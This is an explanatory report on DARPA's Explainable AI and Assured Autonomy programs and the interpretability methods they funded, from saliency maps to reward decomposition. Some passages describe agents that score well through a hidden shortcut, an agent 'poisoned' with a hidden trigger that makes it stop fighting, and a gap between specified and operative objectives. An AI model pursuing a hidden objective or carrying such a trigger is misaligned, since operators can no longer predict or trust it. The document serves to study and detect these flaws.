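# What DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programs delivered

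## What the two programs were asked to do

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, does little research itself. Its program managers set technical goals, call for proposals, and pay universities and companies to work toward them for a few years. DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which handles computing and software, started two programs on machine learning. Explainable AI (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, sought methods that would let people understand a learned system well enough to know when to rely on it. Assured Autonomy, announced in August 2017, sought evidence that vehicles with learned parts are safe and work correctly, and ways to keep that evidence current while the vehicles operate.

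Both programs arose because machine learning models are hard to understand and test. Programmers write conventional software as rules that other engineers can read and check. In machine learning, an algorithm instead adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data, and nobody writes down the resulting rule or can easily read it off. DARPA's call for proposals for XAI, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), contrasted this with the AI of earlier decades, which reasoned over symbols that people could more or less read and left a trace of its inference steps as a basis for explanation. Those older systems were also expensive and brittle, so the field moved to learned models, which work better but are harder to explain.

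According to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), DARPA expected people to hold back from using AI until they trusted it not to fail. The Defense Science Board (2016), which independently advises the Secretary of Defense, had just published a study of autonomy that heavily emphasized trust. Its half-dozen barriers to trust include machines that perceive the world differently from people and machines whose reactions an operator cannot predict. The National Interest's *The Pentagon Worries That We Don't Trust Our Drones* singled out goals as perhaps the biggest barrier.

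Testing alone could not establish the missing trust in autonomous systems. Sandeep Neema, the program manager of Assured Autonomy, briefed bidders on this in August 2017. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, cited a RAND Corporation report to show that traditional testing would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion. He also quoted the Pentagon's 2015 test strategy, which described testing a highly autonomous system in every state and on every input as an unachievable goal.

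### Explainable AI

DARPA's XAI call, published on August 10, 2016, asked for machine-learning techniques that would enable "end users" to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. Appropriate trust can mean less trust, so a good explanation should also warn users not to rely on a system that is about to fail. DARPA had in mind users who were not engineers, such as an intelligence analyst whose software flags activity for investigation, or a test operator who has watched an autonomous vehicle perform and must decide how to use it on later missions.

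Program manager David Gunning introduced the program to bidders with the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). He reduced these users' needs to six questions that a user should be able to answer: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. A year later, under the same title, Gunning (2017) illustrated the change he wanted with a picture of a cat. An ordinary classifier returns the label "cat" and a probability of 0.93. An explainable one would also list the animal's fur, whiskers and claws, and would show the part of the picture that led to the label.

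DARPA assumed that accuracy and explainability pull against each other, since the most accurate methods of the time, deep neural networks, were also the hardest to explain. It named three ways to ease the tension and funded work on all of them:

- *Deep explanation* changes a neural network or its training so that the network learns features people can recognize, or learns to produce explanations as well as answers.
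- *Interpretable models* use other learning methods, such as causal models, whose structure people can read directly.
- *Model induction* leaves the original model alone. It treats the model as a black box, varies the inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simpler approximate model for people to read.

The work fell into three technical areas. Developer teams built explainable learners, each with a model and an interface that presents its explanations. A psychology team surveyed theories of explanation and was asked to turn them into a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. The third area was evaluation, for which DARPA took no bids because it planned to use a government evaluator.

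Gunning had told bidders to expect 8 to 12 developer teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose eleven, and work began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha list the teams in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. Each developer team worked on problems in data analytics, autonomy, or both.

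| Developer team | Approach | Problem area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Deep networks with explanations that come from the model or take account of the user's beliefs | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Experiments on a trained model that yield a causal model of it | Both |
| UCLA | Graph-structured models with explanations at three levels | Both |
| Oregon State | Programs with choice points that learning fills in | Autonomy |
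| PARC | A cognitive model that mediates between network and user | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Explainable reinforcement learning | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Deep networks that show the evidence they used | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Network neurons matched to concepts such as "wheel" | Data analytics |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models | Data analytics |
| Texas A&M | Simple models trained to mimic deep ones | Data analytics |
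| Rutgers | Training examples chosen to teach the user how the model decides | Data analytics |

In the data analytics problem, a system searches images, video and other records for items of interest, and an analyst decides which of its recommendations to pursue and which are false alarms. In the autonomy problem, an operator sends a simulated vehicle, such as a drone, on missions. The system explains its behavior in a review afterward, and the operator decides which future tasks to delegate to it. DARPA wanted explanations of the vehicle's higher-level decisions and had little interest in its motor control.

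For the first 18 months, developers would demonstrate their systems on their own test problems. For the next 30, under the original plan, they would work on common problems set by the evaluator, and at the end they would deliver software toolkits. The evaluator would assess users' satisfaction, their task performance, whether they trusted the system when they should, and their mental models, meaning their understanding of how the system works. An experimenter can measure a mental model by asking the user to describe the system or predict what it will do next. Gunning's slides listed the ability to correct the system's errors as "extra credit".

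### A tank that learns from its score

For the autonomy problem, DARPA preferred reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) from the Oregon State team built a simplified strategy game in which a tank must attack the object in one of a map's four quadrants. Objects include enemy forts and allied forts and towns. The tank earns points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harming allies. In one move from the study, it earned 21 points for damaging its target and another 100 for destroying it. After a kill, the tank moves to a new map with whatever health it has left.

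The points are the *reward*. The rule that takes the tank from what it observes to an action is its *policy*. The learning system, or *agent*, arrives at this policy by estimating a *Q-value* for each possible action, written Q(s,a): the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Later rewards usually count for a little less than immediate ones, through a discount factor γ that was 0.9 in this game:

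$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots]$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ is the reward one move later, and so on. After 30,000 training games, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

An invented example shows why the tank's choices can puzzle an onlooker. Suppose the game ends after two moves and the tank can fire on a weak enemy fort or a strong one. One shot destroys the weak fort for 121 points, but the next map holds only allies, so the tank must then fire on one of them and lose, say, 100 points. The Q-value of firing on the weak fort is 121 − 0.9 × 100 = 31. Firing on the strong fort earns 21 points for damage now and 121 when it falls on the next shot, so the Q-value is 21 + 0.9 × 121 = 129.9. The tank therefore fires on the strong fort. Someone who sees only the map and the score may well take this for a mistake, and a single total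 per action doesn't show them what went into it.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "The tank never fires on an ally while an enemy is available." A reward assigns a value to each event, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty for hitting an ally. A specification doesn't allow this tradeoff, and the tank either meets it or violates it. Engineers can search for violations by running the tank through simulated maps, or try to prove that none can occur on any map in a stated set.

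### Assured Autonomy

The second program, *Assured Autonomy*, started from specifications. On its program page, DARPA defined a *learning-enabled component* as one whose behavior comes from knowledge that it acquires and updates through a learning process while operating in a changing, unstructured environment. The tank's neural network would qualify, and so would a camera system that has learned to recognize obstacles. The program aimed for *continual assurance* of machines that contain such components. Engineers would first establish safety and correct function provisionally, at design time. They would then monitor, update and evaluate that assurance in operation, as the machine and its surroundings changed. Existing safety standards did not provide for this, because they assumed that a system stops learning once it is in service.

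DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy on August 16, 2017, and explained why it wanted more than the approach then popular with makers of self-driving cars, which was to show that the machine has no more accidents than a human operator. Showing this could take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation reduces the number of trials but gives little confidence about accidents that are both rare and catastrophic.

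Neema divided the work into four technical areas:

- *Design for assurance* covers tools that test a design in simulation or prove things about it. Much of what they produce is conditional evidence, which holds only under stated assumptions, such as that the camera sees scenes like those in its training data.
- *Assurance monitoring and control* covers software that checks those assumptions during operation and enforces safety limits, along with learning methods that respect such limits from the start.
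- *Dynamic assurance* covers the assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The aim was an argument that computers could re-evaluate as evidence came in from the monitors.
- *Integration and experimentation* covers the vehicles on which the other teams would try their tools.

Neema planned three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months, from 2018 to 2022, and gave bidders illustrative targets. Design-time tools should handle a system described by 20 variables, with one or two learning-enabled components, by phase 1, and one described by 100 variables, with four to six such components, by phase 3. Monitoring could use up to half of a vehicle's computing resources at first but only a tenth at the end. The number of physical trials, which he put at 10,000 to 100,000 under existing practice, should fall by a factor of 1,000. His sample vehicle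 was a surface ship that trails an evading vessel. By the second phase, reinforcement learning would choose the ship's course, and the engineers would have to show that the ship still obeyed the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

The vehicles were for use in the air, on land and at sea. Boeing supplied the aircraft, and Inside Defense reported that Boeing's test equipment included a modified Cessna. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how the agency paired teams with vehicles in the first phase. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. worked with Boeing on an aircraft taxiing along an airfield. HRL Laboratories worked with an Army vehicle center on a Polaris MRZR, a light military off-road vehicle that had to follow a planned path around obstacles. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania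 worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor.

### Specified and operative objectives

In the tank game, the *specified objective* is the designers' goal as written in the list of points and any mission order or requirement. The *observed behavior* is the record of what the tank fired at on the maps where somebody was watching. The *operative objective* is the outcome that guides the tank's choices, even where that outcome differs from the list of points.

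These can differ without anyone noticing. Suppose the enemy forts were the largest objects on every training map. A policy of attacking enemy forts and a policy of attacking the largest object would then pick the same targets and earn the same score, so an observer who saw only such maps could not tell them apart. On a map with a large allied fort and a small enemy one, the second policy would attack the ally. This can happen even if the network contains nothing like a written goal. "Attack the largest object" may only be the shortest accurate description of how it chooses targets.

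The list of points can also fall short of what the designers wanted. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates three levels: the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind drew much the same distinction between wishes, blueprint and behavior, Analytics India Magazine reported. Both schemes stop at behavior, but the two tank policies behave identically on the training maps and differ in their operative objectives.

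None of Gunning's six questions is about what a system is trying to achieve. Under the XAI call, users would get the rationale for individual decisions, a sense of the system's strengths and weaknesses, and an idea of how it would behave in future. The last comes nearest to the operative objective, because a user who can predict that the tank will fire on the large allied fort has learned something about what guides it. DARPA wanted operators to make such predictions for missions that the designers had not anticipated. Two developer teams came closer in their own plans. PARC, a research company in Palo Alto, held that explanations should communicate a system's goals, the information it uses, and whether it understands how things work. UCLA planned "utility explanations", which would explain why a system made certain decisions.

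In Assured Autonomy, engineers supplied the goals. In its announcement, DARPA promised evidence that a system can satisfy "explicitly stated functional and safety goals". *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2017) reported that the agency also wanted safety constraints inside the learning process "while meeting learning objectives", which again takes the objectives as given. Under these terms, a tank that prefers large targets is a problem only if the preference leads it to break a stated requirement. The rule against firing on allies would catch the problem on a map where the preference led the tank to fire on them, but a rule about speed or fuel would not.

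## Explaining which inputs and internal features drive a decision

When the tank's network chooses a large enemy fort, it might be responding to the fort's size, its allegiance, or something elsewhere on the map. Several XAI teams built methods to find out which. The methods differ in what researchers need to use them and in the results they produce.

| Method | Starting material | Result |
|---|---|---|
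| Saliency by perturbation | The network and one input picture | A heat map of the regions that affect the output |
| Network dissection | The network and pictures with labeled objects | A concept name for a single neuron |
| Causal experiments | A trained agent and a simulator that researchers can alter | A model of which conditions change the agent's action |
| Counterfactual states | The network and a long record of its play | A slightly altered picture in which the agent would act differently |
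| Mimic models | The network's inputs and outputs | A simpler model that approximates the network |
| Extracted finite-state machines | A network with memory and a record of its play | A diagram of internal states and the steps between them |

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input that a network's output is most sensitive to. It is usually made by calculating how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues at Oregon State (2018) tried this on agents that play old Atari console games from the pixels on the screen, and found the maps poor. Tiny pixel changes often don't correspond to anything that could happen in the game. The researchers instead blurred a small patch of the screen, ran the network again and measured how much its output changed. They chose a blur because it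 removes information and adds little, whereas a gray square introduces new edges, which might make an image classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant.

Let $I_t$ be the screen at time $t$. The altered screen is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M(i,j))+A(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole screen, $M(i,j)$ is a mask that is strongest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades with distance, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is blurry around $(i,j)$ and sharp elsewhere. The network gives every possible action a raw score, which it later converts into a probability. With $\pi_u$ for the list of raw scores, the saliency of the patch is

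$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of screens so far and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the current screen altered.

In an invented example, an agent scores its three possible actions 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 0.8, 1.5 and 0.1, so the ball's saliency is ½(1.2² + 1.0² + 0²) = 1.22. Blurring an empty corner changes only the last score, to 0.2, so the corner's saliency is 0.005. Repeating this across the screen gives the map. Squaring removes the sign of each change, so a bright patch shows that an area affects the choice but not which action it favors. The network also estimates future reward, and Greydanus and colleagues mapped that estimate the same way in a second color.

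The researchers' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps suggested a cruder strategy, because the agent's output depended on little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent and the ball always behave the same way.

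The map does not fully support that conclusion. The network had a memory of earlier screens, and the procedure blurs only the current one. The agent could have already used the ball's position from a few frames earlier and no longer needed it. A dark region shows only that the current view of an object made little difference at that moment, not that the agent ignores the object.

### The hint pixels

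Greydanus and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew in advance what the map ought to show. To produce agents that scored well for the wrong reasons, they encoded a strong "expert" agent's most probable action for each frame in the brightness of a few pixels at the top of the screen. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices, which the agents could do by paying attention to the game or by reading the hint. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels held random values, so only the game could help them.

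The researchers stopped training after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. They could not tell the hinted agents from the controls by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders), with the hinted agents' maps lighting up over the planted pixels.

To test whether the maps would help non-experts, the researchers surveyed 31 Oregon State students. The students watched clips of one hinted agent and one control agent playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. They answered questions, watched the same clips with saliency maps added, and answered again.

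| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hinted agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Of the 31 students, 11 answered correctly without the maps and 18 with them, so 13 still missed the right answer even with the evidence highlighted. With the maps, 67.7 percent identified the hint pixels as the hinted agent's main source of information, whereas the same share had named the ball without them. Because everyone saw the plain video first, some of the gain may have come from a second look.

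DARPA funded this work under contract N66001-17-2-4030, which Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge without naming the program. The program was almost certainly XAI, because Gunning and Aha describe saliency for sequential decisions as part of Oregon State's XAI project.

The experiment is a favorable case for saliency because the cue was a fixed patch of pixels with one function, and the researchers knew where it was. Anyone who already suspected those pixels could have scrambled them and watched the hinted agents fail. The map was useful because it highlighted the pixels without anyone needing a reason to suspect them.

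### Where saliency maps mislead

A saliency map that reflects what a network learned should change when the network's weights are randomized. Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this check to image classifiers in 2018. Some saliency techniques produced the same maps even after the researchers randomized the network's parameters or its training labels, according to *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021). Such a map may trace the outlines of objects and look convincing, but it carries no information about what the network learned.

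The blurring method does better on an informal version of this check. Greydanus and colleagues mapped their agents at several points in training, beginning with untrained ones. The Breakout maps changed with learning, from unfocused at first to centered on the ball and the paddle later, although the researchers did not run a controlled randomization test.

A saliency map can mislead people about an agent even when it reflects what the network learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. All 46 treated bright regions as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behavior. Only three had further experimental evidence. No test could conceivably check some of the claims, such as one that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

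Atrey and colleagues proposed that researchers state which object is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behavior results, so that an experiment could refute the claim. Researchers should then change the game and see whether the claim holds. Atrey and colleagues used editable versions of Atari games, so they could move a wall or an enemy and let the game draw the new screen. Blurring doesn't work for this because it produces screens the game could never generate. They tested three claims, using agents they had trained themselves.

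- In Breakout, strong players dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball up behind the wall. The map of one agent was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that it had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the brightness should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they shifted them to the right, more so. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was.
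- In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, made it random, or ran it backward. The agent's play suffered by different amounts, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ran from 0.041 to 0.274.
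- Also in Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to be brighter, as if the agent had learned to watch for close threats. Over 1,000 frames there was no substantial correlation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies nearer or farther had an effect close to zero.

The enemy example is the most uncomfortable of the three, because the pattern that suggested the explanation, which Atrey and colleagues had seen by eye in the videos, wasn't there. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but cannot support an explanation by themselves. They studied only two games and one type of agent, so their results do not show how often such claims fail. The hint-pixel result is compatible with theirs, because Greydanus and colleagues used the map only to find where the output was sensitive, and they had added the hint pixels themselves, so they knew what the map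 should show.

### Matching neurons to concepts

A saliency map highlights a region of an image but doesn't show what about that region mattered. *Network dissection* is a method for finding neurons in an image network that respond to concepts people have names for. Researchers run the network on a large set of pictures in which people have outlined and labeled objects and parts. For each neuron, they mark where it responds strongly and compare those areas with the outlines. The usual score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If a neuron responds over 100 pixels, wheels cover 120, and the two share 80, the score is 80 / 140, or 0.57. Researchers name the neuron after the concept with the highest score, if that score is high enough.

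Raytheon BBN used neuron labels of this kind in its XAI system for answering questions about images. According to Gunning and Aha, the system was meant to translate the neurons active during a decision into a sentence, such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars", and to highlight the image regions associated with the neurons that most influenced the answer.

A neuron's label is not enough evidence that the network reached its answer because of that neuron. A high score for "wheel" shows that the neuron tends to respond where there are wheels, but the network might still reach its answer through other neurons. To find out, researchers would have to switch the wheel neuron off and see whether the answer changes. Labels also depend on the list of concepts. A neuron that responds to anything round will be labeled a wheel detector if the labeled pictures contain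 wheels and few other round things.

Oregon State planned to train a second network that compresses a decision network's logic into a small number of features, and then to have experts examine and describe those features. This removes the need for a fixed list of concepts but relies more on the experts' judgment.

### Experiments on a trained agent

Charles River Analytics tried to identify the causes of a network's decisions directly. Its system, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), looks for how a network represents user-defined concepts, then systematically includes or removes those concepts and records the effect on the output. From these experiments it builds a causal model, which describes what changes when one condition changes and the rest stay fixed. Gunning and Aha report that the team demonstrated the approach on pedestrian detection and on Amidar.

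Experimenting on concepts is harder than experimenting on pixels. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), which describes the Charles River team's work, gives the example of a vision system that misses a pedestrian. A useful explanation would be that the system would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothing, but its input is pixels, with no setting for clothing. The team therefore learned a separate causal model for its game agents, whose inputs described the agent's surroundings in terms a user would recognize and whose outputs were the agent's actions.

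The first agent that the team studied had learned to play Amidar with a standard method that estimates Q-values. It finished most or all of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, sometimes by turning into a side passage at the last moment. The team expected explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have kept going", but got nothing sensible because the agent did not react consistently to the altered situations. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect the agent itself. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere, and the score fell sharply every time.

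Druce and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorized good choices for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for others. They compare it to an actor who leaves the room because the script calls for it. This was a useful discovery, and it came from a failure of the explanation method. It also fits what Atrey and colleagues saw when they altered the score in the same game, although that was a different agent. (Jensen was a member of both groups.)

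The researchers then tested other learning methods and found the same weakness in all of them, to some extent. Agents did well where they had trained and badly when the surroundings changed, even subtly. Varied training helped. In CoinRun, a game that generates many levels, an agent that learned its policy directly succeeded on 90 percent of new levels after training on 10,000 variants, compared with 80 percent for the agent that learned Q-values.

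Even with an accurate causal model, many changes to a situation would have altered the decision, and a user has time to look at only a few. Druce and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which flowers die because nobody watered them. Both the gardener and the Queen of England could have saved them, but only the gardener's failure counts as an explanation. The researchers had no general way to automate that judgment.

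CAMEL did help people in the team's final study, which used the strategy game StarCraft II. Players defended a base and could hand part of their force to an AI helper. As with the hint pixels, the researchers had planted a flaw for people to find. They "poisoned" the helper so that it stopped fighting under certain conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. After seeing CAMEL's explanations, players made better choices about when to use the helper, and some moved their own units to draw enemies away from the place that triggered the failure. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. Druce and colleagues don't state the number of participants in this account.

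### Counterfactual states and the flawed agent

Causal experiments need a simulator that researchers can edit. Olson and colleagues, also at Oregon State, wanted a method that needs only the network and a record of its play. Their *counterfactual state* is a game screen changed as little as possible so that the agent would act differently. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but in the counterfactual state, one enemy is gone and the agent moves right.

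The procedure starts from the agent's internal summary of the screen $s$, a list of 256 numbers that the network computes just before choosing an action. Call it $A(s)$. Altering these numbers freely tends to produce combinations that never occur in play, so Olson and colleagues train an additional network to translate the summary into a better-behaved space and back. They write the translation as $E_w$ and the return as $D_w$. For a chosen alternative action $a'$, they search for the point

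$$z_w^*=\arg\min_{z_w}\left\{\lVert z_w-E_w(A(s))\rVert_2^2+\log\bigl(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),a')\bigr)\right\}$$

The first term keeps the new point close to the original. The second falls as the probability $\pi$ of the alternative action rises, so the search moves just far enough to make the agent prefer $a'$. A generator network then draws the screen for the new point. The user sees the original screen, the altered one, and an image highlighting the difference.

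The method is weak at drawing the altered screen. Small objects, such as a shot in Space Invaders, sometimes vanish. In the submarine game Seaquest, the generator once drew two submarines, which never happens in the game. Thirty people rated screens for realism on a scale from 1 to 6. Real screens averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00, and screens from a simplified version of the generator 1.93.

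In their main study, Olson and colleagues tested whether people without expertise in machine learning could use the method to pick out a flawed agent. They trained two Space Invaders agents, one normally and the other with the strip of the screen that shows the player's ship masked, so it never saw its own position. The flawed agent needed 160 million training steps, compared with 50 million for the normal one, but ended with nearly the same average score. They had tried other kinds of blindness but dropped them, mostly because viewers could spot the effect in the agent's play.

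Sixty people took part, about half of them undergraduates and the rest from the local community. Each participant played the game for five minutes, watched each agent play a full episode, and said which agent had a malfunction and what it could not see. Each then looked at 20 explanations, ten per agent, and noted which objects the agent seemed to respond to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own notes and answered the same two questions again.

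Half of the participants saw counterfactual states. The other half saw a simpler kind of explanation, the *nearest neighbor*. This was a recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently, chosen from 25 million because the agent's internal summary of it was the most similar to its summary of the current screen. These frames were real, but they often looked very different from the screen they were meant to explain.

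| | Counterfactual states (30 people) | Nearest neighbor (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent from video alone | 17 (57%) | 19 (63%) |
| Picked the flawed agent after explanations | 27 (90%) | 14 (47%) |
| Identified the specific flaw after explanations | 60% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had identified the specific flaw from the videos. Guessing would have led 12.5 percent of participants to name both the right agent and the right flaw, so the nearest-neighbor group hardly beat chance. That group's drop from 19 to 14 was not statistically significant. The counts show that counterfactual states helped people find the flawed agent but do not show this for nearest-neighbor explanations, although Olson and colleagues write in one passage that both kinds helped.

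This is the best evidence from these experiments that an explanation can expose a hidden defect to ordinary users, but it has limits. The researchers told participants that one agent was defective and gave them four possible blind spots to choose from. Testers would have neither piece of information in real acceptance testing. The defect was also easier to spot because the ship stayed where it was in every counterfactual state for the flawed agent. Olson and colleagues had also increased one generator setting for that agent to make the changes in its pictures easier to see, so the two agents' explanations were produced with slightly different settings.

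### Simpler models that stand in for the network

A *mimic model* is a simple model, such as a decision tree, that researchers train to reproduce a network's outputs and then examine in place of the network. It is a form of what DARPA called model induction. Texas A&M applied this approach to data from social media, news sites and image collections. Saulières (2026) covers more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and finds that decision trees are the most common stand-in for an agent's policy.

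Researchers judge a mimic by how often it agrees with the original system, but a mimic with high agreement can still give a wrong explanation. Suppose a tank fires on the largest object, and on every map the enemy fort is the largest object. A tree with the rule "fire on the enemy fort" would agree perfectly with the tank, and so would a tree with the correct rule. Which rule the training produces depends on the method for growing trees, so it gives no information about how the tank decides. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a general trade-off in which a mimic works with whichever AI technique currently performs best, but gives an explanation that inherently differs from the way the system operates.

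Some stand-ins approximate the system only near one decision. LIME, which Gunning and Aha cite as an example of model induction, fits its simple model to variations of a single input. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticizes LIME and similar tools for blurring the distinction between correlation and causation, and warns that explanations can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the predicted outcome. This criticism is stronger when users take the explanation as information about the world than when they take it as an explanation of the network. A network may use a variable that is unrelated to the outcome, for instance to cancel out noise in another variable, and an explanation that highlights it is then correct about the network. The warning is a conceptual argument, not a new test of these tools.

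A *finite-state machine* is a stand-in for networks with memory. It has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, like a turnstile that is locked until someone pays and locks again after they pass. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, stores its memory as a long list of numbers that can take endlessly many values. To extract a machine, researchers group the memory values into a limited number of codes, do the same for the inputs, run the agent, and record which code follows which. They then merge states that behave alike and draw the result as a diagram. Anurag Koul, Alan Fern and Sam Greydanus, who also worked on the hint-pixel experiment, published a method of this kind in 2019, which Saulières classes with the stand-ins.

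Such a diagram could settle whether the agent had learned a fixed series of moves, which the Pong maps left open. If it had, the machine would step from state to state regardless of where the ball was. But the grouping can merge memories that differ in some rare but important situation, and the diagram covers only what happened in the recorded games. The states are also unlabeled, so somebody has to look at the screens that go with each one and decide what it stands for, which brings back the problem of reading meanings into patterns.

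### Dependence and purpose

When these methods work, they establish that a decision depends on some input or internal feature, but not why. Atrey and colleagues offered two explanations for why the score in Amidar appeared bright in the saliency map. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward. Or, because the game runs the same way each time, it might have used the score like a clock to look up its next move. Either explanation would make the score salient, and under either one, altering the score could hurt the agent's play.

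Better-chosen experiments can narrow the possibilities. Shrinking the enemy fort would show whether the tank's choice depends on size, which would help identify its operative objective, but only an engineer who already had size in mind would try it. Observers without a hypothesis often invent a purpose for the system. Druce and colleagues note that players in their StarCraft II study turned simple habits, such as attacking the nearest enemy, into human-like stories with goals and tactics. One player thought that the AI would "go for the biggest guy".

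Greydanus and colleagues ran into the same limit when they used saliency maps to find out why some agents played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player loses a life when a ghost catches her. The maps showed that the agent tracked the corridors of the maze but not the ghosts. To find a likely reason, the researchers had to look at the game's rewards, where they saw that the agent received zero reward instead of a penalty when a ghost caught it.

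## Explaining what an agent values and expects

The researchers understood why the Ms. Pac-Man agent neglected the ghosts only after they looked at the game's rewards. Oregon State's XAI team developed *reward decomposition*, a method that shows users this information. It splits an agent's reward, and the Q-values the agent learns from that reward, into named parts so that users can see the trade-offs behind a choice.

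### Splitting the score into named parts

Earlier researchers had split rewards to make agents learn faster. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues split them to explain agents' decisions. The programmer labels each reward in the code with a type, for example damage to the enemy or damage from the enemy in a strategy game. The agent still learns to earn the highest total reward, and the labels only track how much of it comes from each type.

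If $C$ is the set of types, the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a)$$

A Q-value is an expected sum of future rewards, so its terms can be regrouped by type:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{c}r_{t,c}\Big]=\sum_{c}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_{t,c}\Big]=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $r_{t,c}$ is the reward of type $c$ received $t$ moves from now, and $Q_c(s,a)$ is the future reward of that type. The agent learns every $Q_c$, adds them up for each action, and takes the action with the highest sum. The agent therefore uses the $Q_c$ values themselves to choose, whereas a mimic model only imitates the choice.

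An invented example has a tank that can take action A or action B:

| | Enemy damage | Enemy destroyed | Friendly damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 50 | 30 | −40 | 40 |
| Action B | 20 | 20 | −15 | 25 |
| Difference, A − B | +30 | +10 | −25 | +15 |

The totals show only that A is better by 15. The bottom row, which Erwig and colleagues call a *reward difference explanation*, shows that A harms allies more but that its gains against the enemy outweigh the harm.

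With many reward types, this row becomes long. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. If $\Delta_c$ is the difference for type $c$ and $d$ is the total size of the negative differences, the set is

$$\text{MSX}^+=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

A program finds it by adding advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds $d$. In the example, $d$ is 25, so the enemy damage advantage of 30 is enough by itself. If that advantage were only 20, the explanation would also need enemy destruction, and A's total would be only 5 higher.

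In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues added a second list, of the disadvantages that make every item on the first list necessary. In the altered example, dropping the smaller advantage leaves 20. Friendly damage is 25, which exceeds 20, so it goes on the second list.

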